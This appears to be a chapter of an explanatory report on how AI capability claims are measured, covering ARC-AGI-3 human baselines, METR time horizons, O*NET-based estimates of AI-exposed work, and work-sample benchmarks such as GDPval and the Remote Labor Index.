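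ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to succeed with the Standard harness, which also treats every company's model alike. But the human participants could remember what they had been thinking a minute earlier without having to write it down first, so the adapter seems to allow a fairer comparison with people in that respect. The adapter also contains no strategies for the games, so it doesn't give models human help in playing them. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, although it said in April that its official leaderboard wouldn't use a harness.

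With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. This comparison goes with the 98.6% score, not the 99.9% score. Because the human baseline, h, excludes everyone who failed, Astra's lead over the typical participant is larger than these figures. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. A person given $342 to spend on each game would presumably take longer over it.

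When the benchmark launched in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5%. By November, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%.

When ARC Prize released its human data, it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Its refusal to call Astra AGI is consistent with that statement if matching people on the games is necessary but not sufficient for AGI. ARC Prize had said from the start that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI, and it now points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The human baseline is still an odd threshold, because failing to reach it counted as evidence against AGI, but reaching it doesn't settle whether a system is AGI.

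### Measuring AI in hours of human work

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds with a given probability. For example, a model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has about an even chance of completing a task that takes an expert two hours. The model itself usually finishes much faster.

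METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its experts as professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. Most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI, but they don't know the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. A programmer who already knew the code would often be quicker, so a task that METR counts as two hours might take an experienced employee much less time. An AI with a two-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily do two hours of that employee's work.

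To calculate a horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve can be written as

P = 1 / (1 + (t / T)^k)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time an expert needs, T is the 50% time horizon, and k controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals T, the fraction is 1/2.

A model's time horizon is much shorter for someone who can't tolerate failures. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) notes from METR's report that GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% reliability and 25 minutes at 80%. Those two figures imply a k of about 0.8. On the same curve, the horizon would be about nine minutes at 90% reliability and half a minute at 99%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

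The choice of reliability level also changes when a model is said to reach a given horizon. The 50% horizon is about 5.5 times the 80% one, or about two and a half doublings. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes horizons as doubling a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. At one doubling every seven months, a model would reach any given horizon at 80% reliability about 17 months after another had reached it at 50%. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a faster rate of one doubling every four months, which would shorten the delay to about ten months. Both estimates assume that the ratio stays the same. METR says the two trends are very similar, but this is only limited support for that assumption, because METR (2026) also explains that the 80% figure isn't an independent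 measurement. With only two parameters, the curve can't fit easy and hard tasks separately, so a model that improves on very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon.

A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks near its 50% horizon. Among tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who knew which tasks were in the first group could rely on GPT-5 completely for those.

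The human times are less certain than the horizons make them look. METR usually takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which ignores people who failed. When ErnestScribbler (2026) included failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, the horizons rose by 28–47%. They rose because a task that some experts fail is harder than the successful times suggest, so an AI that completes it deserves more credit. If METR's experts were systematically faster or slower than average, by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more trustworthy than any single horizon. However, the doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, and ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

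Human time isn't a perfect measure of difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans between about two and 30 minutes were similarly hard for the systems. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

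For the strongest models, the main problem is a shortage of long tasks with measured human times. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Soon afterwards it estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, which ranges from most of a day's work to more than a week's. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

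METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. In the full title, these capabilities also "are getting harder to measure". The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America, along with some that require judgement. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than humans. Neither result is measured in hours. The first depends on what a small group of specialists considers useful, which is a much more demanding baseline than a freelancer's completion time.

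### What reviewers have found

In January 2021, Microsoft's DeBERTa model scored 90.3 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, against a human baseline of 89.8. For several of the tasks, the human score came from up to 100 test questions. Five crowd workers answered each question, and the majority answer counted. If a group gets 90 out of 100 questions right, the 95% margin of error is about six points. Averaging eight tasks of that size would reduce it to about two points, which is still four times DeBERTa's lead.

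Simone Tedeschi and colleagues examined SuperGLUE and SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023). They found that humans and machines often answered different sets of questions, with humans answering only a small sample. Some of the official answers were wrong, which favours a model that has learned to imitate the people who wrote them. Information about those people, their pay and their training was incomplete. Researchers also tended to compare the best of many systems with an average person. In SQuAD, the human score measured how closely one crowd worker's answer matched other workers' answers, so a person could lose marks for an extra word.

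Those two benchmarks are old, and a more recent review covers many more comparisons. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency* (2025), Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 studies that compared AI with people, using a checklist that covered baseline design, participant recruitment, testing, analysis and documentation. They concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support reliable comparisons. Their recommendations are mostly standard practice in psychology, such as defining the population before recruiting, justifying the sample size, giving people and AI comparable instructions, and reporting uncertainty.

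Newer benchmarks still use "human" for very different groups. *VISTA* (2026), which tests AI on visual puzzles and games, uses three human references: ARC-AGI-3's panel, 106 people recruited online, and 16 adults with at least a bachelor's degree who took a test called Baby Vision. The third group averaged 92.3% on the questions used, but a reader who sees only that score can't tell that everyone in the group had a degree.

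### What a sound baseline takes

The examples above suggest a few requirements for human baselines. Evaluators should choose people who match the claim, whether it concerns ordinary adults or top experts, and give them the same questions as the AI, with comparable tools and memory. Participants need enough time and a reason to try. If the AI gets 32 attempts at each question, it should be compared with people who can also check their work. Evaluators should count the people who fail, and publish the spread of results as well as the average, so readers can see what happens with a different cut-off.

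A more precise human baseline costs more because it requires testing more people. If half of a group of ten people solve a game, the 95% margin of error on the success rate is about 31 percentage points. Reducing it to 10 points takes about 100 people, and reducing it to 5 takes about 400. Ten people per game was enough for ARC Prize because it averages over many games, but ten is too few to measure how hard any single game is.

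Recruiting people online is cheaper than supervising them in person, but Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that 33–46% of crowd workers had used a language model for a summarising task. If workers do the same on a benchmark, its human baseline becomes unreliable, which is a good argument for testing people in person, as ARC Prize did. At ARC Prize's rates, fees for 486 people would come to about $60,000 if each attended one session, before bonuses, staff and rent.

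A test of ten broad abilities, such as the one Burnell and colleagues propose, would cost around $170,000 in participants' fees, assuming 100 adults, two hours of testing per ability and ARC Prize's rate of about $87 an hour. That is about nine times the cost of Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3, but evaluators could reuse the human results for every later model, as long as the questions stayed secret and the conditions remained comparable.

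Human baselines cost more for long expert tasks. If specialists charge $100 an hour, paying three of them to attempt an eight-hour task costs $2,400, and 31 such tasks cost about $74,000. A task that takes a month, or 160 hours, costs $48,000 for three people, and some of them may fail or quit. Evaluators can instead ask experts to estimate how long such a task would take, as METR does for some of its tasks. This is much cheaper, but it makes the human baseline least reliable for the long projects on which the strongest models now need testing.

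## Occupational task databases and the share of work AI can do

In 2005, AI pioneer Nils Nilsson suggested replacing Turing's imitation game with an *employment test*, which an AI would pass by doing the jobs that people do for pay. Researchers could track progress by the fraction of those jobs that machines performed acceptably. *What is AGI?* (2013), published by the AI risk institute MIRI, presents the test as a possible definition of AGI, and a more demanding one than going through university as an ordinary student.

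The sample of jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides includes meeting planner, housekeeping cleaner, receptionist, financial examiner, computer programmer and roofer's helper. An AI without a body could do at most four of these six, however intelligent it was. Nilsson also wanted a single system that people could teach to do any job.

OpenAI's phrase "most economically valuable work" is a vaguer version of Nilsson's test. Nilsson specified that he was counting jobs, but OpenAI's "most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages.

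### What O*NET records

Researchers who estimate the share of work AI can do usually start from O*NET, a database of occupations that the US Department of Labor sponsors. It has detailed records for 923 occupations and divides their work into 18,796 tasks. A barber's tasks, for example, include cutting hair and sterilising instruments.

Most of the task ratings come from people who do the job. According to O*NET's account of its sampling methods, the survey team contacts workplaces and sends questionnaires to some of their employees. The team aims for 20 completed copies of each questionnaire for each occupation, but may stop at 15. When workers are hard to find, it turns to experts with at least five years' experience of doing, teaching or supervising the job. It has increasingly relied on these experts because fewer workplaces and employees now respond.

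Respondents say whether each task is relevant to their job, how often they do it, and how important it is on a scale from 1 to 5. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) points out that the questionnaire doesn't define "importance". Barbers give high ratings to both cutting hair and sterilising instruments, though they presumably spend much longer cutting hair. The questionnaire has no questions about how long a task takes or what it is worth. Wages come from a separate government survey and apply to whole occupations, so there is no way to look up the value of a single task.

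The ratings can be quite old. O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* shows that each annual update from 2020 to 2025 renewed the task ratings of 78 to 100 occupations. At that pace, updating all 923 occupations would take about ten years. The August 2026 update covered 205, according to the database's *What's New?* (2026) page, but at most 453 occupations can have had new task ratings since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Staff also keep a task on the list only if its relevance rating meets a minimum, which they raised from 10% to 25% in 2024. This change affected 466 task statements in 228 occupations that weren't otherwise getting new ratings.

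The database covers only work that somebody currently pays for, so it includes childcare by a nanny but not by a parent. That is reasonable for a measure of the labour market, but it leaves out a large part of what people can do.

### One economy, six percentages

Suppose an economy has only four occupations, and an AI does some share of the tasks in each.

| Occupation | Tasks | Workers | Wage | Total wages | Share of tasks AI does |
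|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 20 | 2 million | $130,000 | $260 billion | 80% |
| Nurse | 25 | 3 million | $90,000 | $270 billion | 25% |
| Retail seller | 15 | 4 million | $35,000 | $140 billion | 40% |
| Lawyer | 20 | 1 million | $150,000 | $150 billion | 75% |

If every occupation counts equally, the AI's share of the work is (80 + 25 + 40 + 75) / 4, or 55%. If every worker counts equally, it is (2 × 80 + 3 × 25 + 4 × 40 + 1 × 75) / 10, or 47%. The other methods work the same way.

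| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Each occupation counts equally | 55% |
| Each task counts equally | 54% |
| Each worker counts equally | 47% |
| Each dollar of wages counts equally | 54% |
| Each dollar of wages counts equally, developers and lawyers only | 78% |
| Share of workers in jobs where AI does most of the tasks | 30% |

This AI does most of the economy's work or less than half of it, depending on how the share is calculated. The share is lowest when weighted by employment because nurses and retail sellers make up seven-tenths of the workforce. Weighting by wages raises it because developers and lawyers earn more. The last row applies a pass rule to each job before counting workers, so the AI gets no credit for doing 40% of a retail seller's tasks.

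Weighting by wages is probably the closest match for "economically valuable", but wages are a poor guide to the value of care work, and they make a lawyer's hour count for more than four times as much as a retail seller's. Weighting by employment is better for estimating how many people AI could affect. There is also a case for weighting occupations equally. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) does this within each broad occupational group, so that the result describes kinds of work and doesn't change whenever people change jobs. This is useful for studying employment, but it makes a rare occupation count as much as a common one.

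All six percentages assume that every task within a job takes the same amount of time. If the four tasks the AI can't do take up half of a developer's week, the AI can do 50% of the developer's work instead of 80%. That change alone lowers the AI's wage-weighted share of work from 54% to 45%.

### 47% or 9% of jobs

In 2013, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of the University of Oxford estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. With the help of machine-learning researchers, they labelled 70 occupations as either fully automatable or not. They took nine measures from O*NET that reflect how much each job depends on dexterity, creativity and social skills. They trained a statistical model on these measures for the 70 labelled occupations, then used it to estimate the probability that each of 702 occupations could be automated. They counted everyone in an occupation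 as high-risk if its probability was above 70%.

Three years later, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn put the figure for the US at 9%. They objected that Frey and Osborne had treated everyone with the same job title as doing the same work, when workers' answers to the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills show that they don't. Many bookkeepers and shop assistants, for instance, spend part of their time working with colleagues or dealing with customers. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn estimated how Frey and Osborne's probabilities related to workers' tasks and other characteristics, then used the result to calculate a separate probability for each person.

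Much of the gap between Frey and Osborne's 47% and Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn's 9% comes from the 70% cut-off for high risk. Suppose an occupation has ten workers and a probability of 75%, so all ten count as high-risk. If information about their individual tasks puts six at 65% and four at 90%, the average is still 75%, but only four count as high-risk. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn's estimates clustered towards the middle of the range, where few workers reach 70%. They started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities, so a more pessimistic view of what computers can do can't explain the lower figure.

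The task-based figure is more believable as a description of people's jobs, because one bookkeeper's job differs from another's. However, both estimates depend on a few researchers' opinions about 70 occupations in 2013, and neither study tested a machine on any of the work.

### How many workers are "exposed"

Most recent estimates use a different question, from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) by Tyna Eloundou, Sam Manning, Pamela Mishkin and Daniel Rock. They asked whether a large language model could cut the time a task takes by at least half without lowering the quality of the work. A task that meets this standard is *exposed*. A task scores 1 if the model alone is enough, 0 if the time can't be halved, and a value in between if the model would need additional software or the task depends on interpreting images.

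Eloundou and colleagues published six versions of their measure, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS). Three use ratings by people and three use ratings by GPT-4. In each group, one version gives the in-between tasks no credit, one gives them half credit and one gives them full credit.

Estimates of how many workers are exposed to AI depend heavily on which ratings are used. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) counts the US workers whose occupations score above 0.5, which means roughly that more than half of their work is exposed. It does so first with GPT-4's ratings from 2023, then with new ratings by seven openly available models. The new ratings use an updated standard that assumes AI can operate browsers and office software.

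| Credit for in-between tasks | Workers above 0.5, GPT-4's ratings | Workers above 0.5, new ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million (4%) | 13.9 million (11%) |
| Half | 36.2 million (28%) | 39.0 million (30%) |
| Full | 74.1 million (57%) | 48.7 million (37%) |

With GPT-4's task ratings unchanged, the share of workers in mostly exposed jobs ranges from one in 24 to more than half, depending on how much credit is given for software that doesn't exist yet. Mouchel and colleagues say that no data can settle that choice. This is true of an index meant to describe the present, but once somebody builds the software, researchers can test whether it halves the time a task takes. The in-between category, which holds tasks that depend on such software, should therefore shrink as companies build more of it. The new ratings already put fewer tasks there and more in the directly exposed category.

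The new ratings also depend on what the models read before judging a task. Mouchel and colleagues gave them news reports, research abstracts and information about working conditions, and told them to rate each task by the part that takes the most time. With half credit, this produced the 39.0 million in the table. When the same seven models rated the same tasks without the extra material and instructions, the total was 69.0 million. That is 53% of workers, so whether the total is a majority depends on the prompt.

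Published figures can differ even when they come from the same ratings. Mouchel and colleagues report GPT-4's score for legal occupations as 49%. Euronews (2026), describing an Anthropic study that used ratings from Eloundou and colleagues, gives 89%. Either figure could appear in a headline about how much legal work AI can do. The two calculations weight occupations differently, but the figures probably differ mainly because the higher one counts every task with an in-between rating in full.

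### Weighting tasks by time

Eloundou and colleagues give a job's core tasks twice the weight of its supplemental ones. Other researchers weight tasks by their importance ratings, but this makes almost no difference. In *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026), occupation scores weighted by importance had a correlation of 0.9995 with unweighted scores. Importance ratings run only from 1 to 5, so no task can have more than five times the weight of another. The time tasks take can vary much more.

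Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimated the time workers spend on each task from how often they do it and how long it takes each time. They took the frequencies from O*NET. To estimate the durations, they asked GPT-5.2 which task in a pair takes longer, then looked for durations that fitted the frequencies and the model's rankings and added up to seven hours of work a day.

| Occupation | Exposed share using core and supplemental weights | Exposed share of working time |
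|---|---|---|
| Massage therapists | 44% | 16% |
| Actuaries | 37% | 89% |

Weighting tasks by the time workers spend on them replaced 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations. Travel agents, telemarketers and several clerical jobs dropped out, and economists, statisticians and poets came in. The weighting also lowered the exposed share of most occupations but raised it for the most exposed ones. It makes a difference because workers divide their time unevenly among tasks. Massage therapists have several exposed tasks, such as writing treatment plans and keeping records, but spend most of their time giving massages. Actuaries spend most of their time on calculation and analysis, even though many of their tasks involve negotiating or explaining things to people.

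These time estimates are provisional. For 64% of occupations, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had to drop some of GPT-5.2's rankings to find any solution. They checked the rankings with only ten or eleven workers in each of five occupations, all office or customer service jobs. The rankings agreed with the workers' combined view about as well as a typical worker did, which is encouraging but provides little evidence about roofers or nurses. Still, imperfect estimates are better than assuming that all tasks take equally long, such as giving a massage and writing it down afterwards.

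### Counting only remote work

Many claims about AGI leave out physical work, either explicitly or by referring to "cognitive" or "remote" jobs. In 2020, Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated how many US jobs people can do entirely from home. They used answers to O*NET's surveys to exclude occupations that involve activities such as working outdoors every day, operating vehicles or spending a lot of time handling objects. The remaining occupations accounted for 37% of US jobs and 46% of wages.

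A system passes the AI Futures Project's test for a TED-AI if it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs. If Dingel and Neiman's classification is about right, that would be 35% of all jobs, and about 44% of wages, assuming that the automated jobs pay as much on average as other remote jobs. An AI could therefore pass one of the most demanding tests of AGI without being able to do most economically valuable work in the ordinary sense.

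A remote-work filter is a sensible way to study software, since nobody expects a language model to do physical work. It would be misleading only if someone presented a share of remote work as a share of all work, as with the 78% for developers and lawyers in the four-job economy. But the filter is a rough way to separate mental work from physical work. It excludes nurses, and with them a lot of reasoning and record-keeping. Dingel and Neiman also classified nearly all teaching jobs as possible from home, but the fact that a teacher can give lessons by video doesn't mean that pupils will learn as well from a machine.

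Including robots could bring physical jobs back into the calculation. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that today's robots can perform three-quarters of physical tasks in the US, though mostly in limited settings. These tasks take up 34% of all working hours. Combining robots with language models raises the exposed share to about 80% of working time. Someone could use that figure to claim that machines can already do most work of every kind.

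Robots are cheaper than human workers for only 0.3% of job tasks. If robot prices keep falling at the past rate, Anthropic expects that share to take 40 years to reach 10%. Whether cost matters depends on the definition of AGI. Open Philanthropy's definition requires that organisations would find it profitable to use the system, so robots that can do a job but cost several times as much as a human worker wouldn't count. They would count under a definition based only on whether a machine can do the work.

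### What AI could speed up, what it can do and what people use it for

An exposure score measures the share of a job's tasks that AI could speed up, usually with a person still involved. It is easy to misread as the share of the job that AI can do. Suppose AI halves the time a lawyer needs for every task. The exposure score is 100%, but the lawyer still has to work half the original hours, and the AI might not be able to finish any of the tasks alone. *Exposure* is therefore different from *capability*, which is whether AI can do a task to an acceptable standard, and from *use*, which is whether people actually have it do the task.

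OpenAI's charter defines AGI by capability, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans, so high exposure is weak evidence that a system meets the definition. Low exposure in the 2023 ratings isn't strong evidence against it either, because those ratings are opinions about much weaker models. BLS notes that the theoretical measures it uses all assume AI capabilities from mid-2023 or earlier.

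In March 2026, Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic published a measure based on how people use AI. They started with the exposure ratings from Eloundou and colleagues and checked which tasks people were doing at work with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. A task counted in full if Claude did it automatically and by half if Claude helped a person do it. They weighted tasks by estimated time and occupations by employment.

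In computer and mathematical jobs, language models could in theory speed up 94% of tasks, but Claude's use covered only 33%. For 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, it covered no tasks. Eloundou and colleagues rated the task of authorising drug refills and sending prescription information to pharmacies as fully exposed. Massenkoff and McCrory agreed but hadn't seen Claude doing it. Laws, missing software or the need for a person to check the result can keep people from using an AI that is capable of the task.

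Low use doesn't show low capability. Anthropic also can't see work that people do with other companies' models, and a task needs at least 100 observations to count. A task also scores zero if the 2023 ratings called it infeasible, even if people now use Claude for it. Such tasks accounted for only 3% of Claude's use in the data, but as models improve, this rule will exclude more of what they can do, specifically their newest abilities.

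High use doesn't prove much about capability either. People may use AI for one small part of a task, such as drafting the notes after a meeting. Mouchel and colleagues looked at 1,288 tasks with recorded Claude use. Their new ratings, averaged across the seven models and not yet adjusted to match that use, classed 159 of these tasks as unexposed. All seven models agreed on only 46. Many of the tasks rated unexposed included some writing, but workers spent most of the time on something else.

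Anthropic (2026) instead asked workers, surveying about 9,700 Claude users on what share of their work tasks AI could do entirely on its own. This comes closer to measuring capability than the other measures do because it excludes work that AI does with human help. The reported shares were generally higher than the measure based on use and lower than theoretical exposure. More than a third of respondents expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year.

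The respondents were not typical workers, however. About 30% had computing or mathematical jobs, compared with 4% of US employees, and Anthropic excluded people who rarely used Claude. People with at least 15 years in work gave answers about ten percentage points lower than people in their first year. Anthropic suggests that experienced workers have knowledge that is hard for AI to copy, though their jobs may also involve different tasks.

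### What task data can and can't support

Despite these problems, O*NET is a much better starting point than a list drawn up to make a point about AI. Government staff compiled it for other purposes, so neither AI companies nor their critics chose the tasks. It includes nursing, roofing and childcare, which AI benchmarks mostly omit. It is also free, so anyone who dislikes a published estimate can recalculate it with different weights, as Mouchel et al. and Hatgis-Kessell et al. did. OpenAI drew on it to build GDPval.

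The data are also more reliable for ranking jobs than for measuring the total share of work AI can do. When in-between tasks get at least half credit, Mouchel and colleagues' final index and GPT-4's 2023 ratings put occupations in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Time weights change the top of the ranking considerably but leave the same 25 occupations at the bottom. The ranking can help someone choose a career or a government decide where to offer retraining. But a claim about AGI needs the total, and estimates of it range from 4% to 57%.

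In August 2026, BLS published categories of occupational exposure to AI. To combine five sources, it converted each one into percentile ranks, then sorted occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. This is a reasonable way to compare jobs, but it can't show how close AI is to doing most work. If AI became twice as good at every job, the ranks and categories would stay the same.

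BLS also warns that all five sources treat a job as a bundle of independent parts. In many jobs, the parts depend on one another. A developer who writes a program learns how it works, which helps in fixing it later. If an AI writes the program, fixing it may take the developer longer. Adding up tasks one by one would leave out this extra time, so an AI that does 80% of a developer's tasks might save much less than 80% of the developer's time.

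The list also changes in response to AI. In the four-job economy, the AI does 16 of a developer's 20 tasks. Suppose companies stop paying people to do eight of those 16 and leave them entirely to the AI. The next survey would list only 12 tasks for the developer, of which the AI does eight. Its share would fall from 80% to 67%, even though it is doing more of the work. An AI that kept taking over tasks this way might never do a high share of the tasks people were still paid to do.

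Fixing the list at a particular date would solve that problem, but an old list can make the test too easy. In 1800, most American workers farmed, and machines now do most of the work they did by hand. On a list from that year, tractors and combine harvesters might count as doing most economically valuable work, although they aren't generally intelligent. They wouldn't meet Nilsson's preferred standard of a single system that could learn any job, but the percentage of tasks a system can do doesn't show whether it meets that standard.

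## Tests built from paid work

A *work-sample test* gives an AI tasks taken from, or modelled on, paid jobs, and somebody grades the results. It can show whether a contract drafted by an AI is any good, which O*NET's list of a lawyer's tasks can't. These tests should therefore be better evidence than opinions about which jobs are exposed to AI, but their scores vary widely. GPT-6 Astra gets about 21% on one test and 41% on another. On a third it gets 43%, or 73% if half-finished work earns credit. On a fourth, GPT-5.2 Pro, an older OpenAI model, matched or beat experienced professionals on 74% of tasks.

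OpenAI's charter defines AGI as AI that outperforms humans at "most economically valuable work". Someone could have claimed in February 2026 that AI met this definition if they used the fourth test as the domain list, but someone using the first test could still deny that Astra meets it.

### GDPval

The fourth test, OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, the researchers looked for the five "predominantly digital" occupations with the highest total wages, which depend on the number of workers as well as their pay. An occupation counted as predominantly digital if GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, classed at least 60% of its O*NET tasks as digital, after weighting.

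Despite its name, a GDPval score isn't a share of GDP. GDPval selects occupations by total wages but gives each the same number of tasks, so a small occupation counts as much as a large one. The full set has 30 tasks per occupation, 1,320 in all, and the published results come from a public subset with five per occupation. Up to 40% of an included occupation's work can be non-digital, and the test leaves that part out.

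Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and produced the human deliverables. Each task took an expert about seven hours on average. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the unlabeled AI and human deliverables and chose the better one or called it a tie. The blinding was imperfect because Grok's deliverables sometimes included its name. Graders spent more than an hour on each comparison and agreed with one another 71% of the time.

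Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, winning or tying on 47.6% of tasks. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, according to Brand and Burnham's review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026).

The 74% consists of 60% wins and 14% ties. GPT-5.2 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting had 50% wins and 21% ties. Here are four ways to turn those numbers into a headline:

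| Method | GPT-5.2 Pro | GPT-5.2 (xhigh) |
|---|---|---|
| Wins only | 60% | 50% |
| Wins plus half the ties | 67% | 60.5% |
| Wins as a share of comparisons that weren't ties | 70% | 63% |
| Wins plus ties | 74% | 71% |

The two versions are nearly equal when ties are included, and both are far above half. They are ten points apart when only wins count, and the second doesn't outperform professionals at most of the tasks. The charter's word "outperform" suggests counting only wins. Brand and Burnham prefer to include ties because some human deliverables, such as a correct invoice, leave little room for improvement, which is also reasonable. Ties should count if the question is whether AI could replace the professional, but then "outperforms" is the wrong word for the result.

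### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the test with the 21% score, *Remote Labor Index*, from whole freelance projects. They started with the 64 categories of work on Upwork, a site where clients hire freelancers. They removed categories that need physical work, take a long time to show results, or produce something that evaluators can't easily inspect in a web browser. They then bought samples of past work from freelancers, for $41 on average. After more filtering, they had 240 projects in 23 of the categories. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's deliverable. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another wanted an animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

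The projects took freelancers 28.9 hours on average, with a median of 11.5. Three evaluators compare each AI deliverable with the freelancer's. The AI deliverable passes if most evaluators think that it satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's and that a "reasonable client" would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects for which the AI deliverable passes.

In the first results, evaluators accepted the work of the best system, an agent called Manus, on only 2.5% of projects. Evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but two evaluators who each accepted 3% of deliverables at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence of how well evaluators judge close cases.

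Scores have risen quickly since. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in July 2026. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, gives 16.1%, the figure as first published. The Scale Labs leaderboard now lists Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.25% and Astra at 20.83%, a difference of one project out of 240.

Some of the increase from 2.5% to 21% comes from better testing conditions rather than progress in the models themselves. Brand and Burnham point out that agents had one hour per project in the first evaluations. By July 2026 they had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised drafts as a demanding client would. The newer conditions are a fairer test of what the models can do.

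A $50 job and a $10,000 job also count equally toward the automation rate. Manus completed six projects, worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991. Weighting projects by price lowers its score from 2.5% to 1.2%.

### Two tests without a human opponent

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Exam*, grouped occupations by the software they use and left out sectors whose core work isn't digital. Experts from the resulting 55 subfields contributed projects that had taken them days or weeks. The collection has 1,490 tasks, about a tenth of them public. Scripts do most of the grading by comparing the AI's output with an expert's, which costs much less than paying professionals for an hour per comparison.

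The drawback is that every task needs an answer a script can check. Sun and colleagues give "Design an RPG game with monsters" as an unsuitable task because it has no definite answer. Recreating an existing game is suitable. Plenty of paid work is more like designing a new game, and clients argue about whether they like the result.

The exam has two headline numbers. The pass rate is the share of tasks completed in full, and the score gives partial credit. These are some of the results for the 122 public tasks in Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*:

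| Model | Pass rate | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% |

Astra is behind Opus 5.5 on one measure and ahead on the other. On the tasks it didn't complete, it earned about 53% credit on average. The value of partial work depends on the job. A half-finished set of illustrations may save someone a day, while half-correct accounts may have to be redone from the start.

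According to AGI Society, OpenAI reported a third number for Astra, 59.3%. Such a result depends on the tasks, the software and the rule for passing, which can't be determined from the percentage alone. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.5 passed 24.0% of tasks in OpenAI's Codex software and 19.1% in a rival program called Droid. In Codex, it passed 38.1% of the tasks in the easiest tier and none in the hardest. The hardest tier consists of tasks that most agents fail, so the paper's statement that agents pass fewer than 1% of them follows almost automatically from how the tier is defined.

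AutomationBench tests agents on office administration, using workflow patterns supplied by Zapier, whose software connects business applications. *AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) describes a typical task in which an agent has to update customer records, an inbox and a calendar, work out for itself how to send data to each application, and follow a written company policy. A program checks the final state of the records against fixed criteria. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* lists 47 tools and six business functions, including sales, finance and HR. OpenAI reported a score of 41.4% for Astra.

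Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) describes a separate leaderboard with 657 private tasks and a different scoring rule. Its headline score is the share of objectives that a model completes without breaking any guardrail. An agent that completed nine out of ten objectives in every task and broke no guardrails would score 90% under this rule, but zero under a rule that counted only fully completed tasks.

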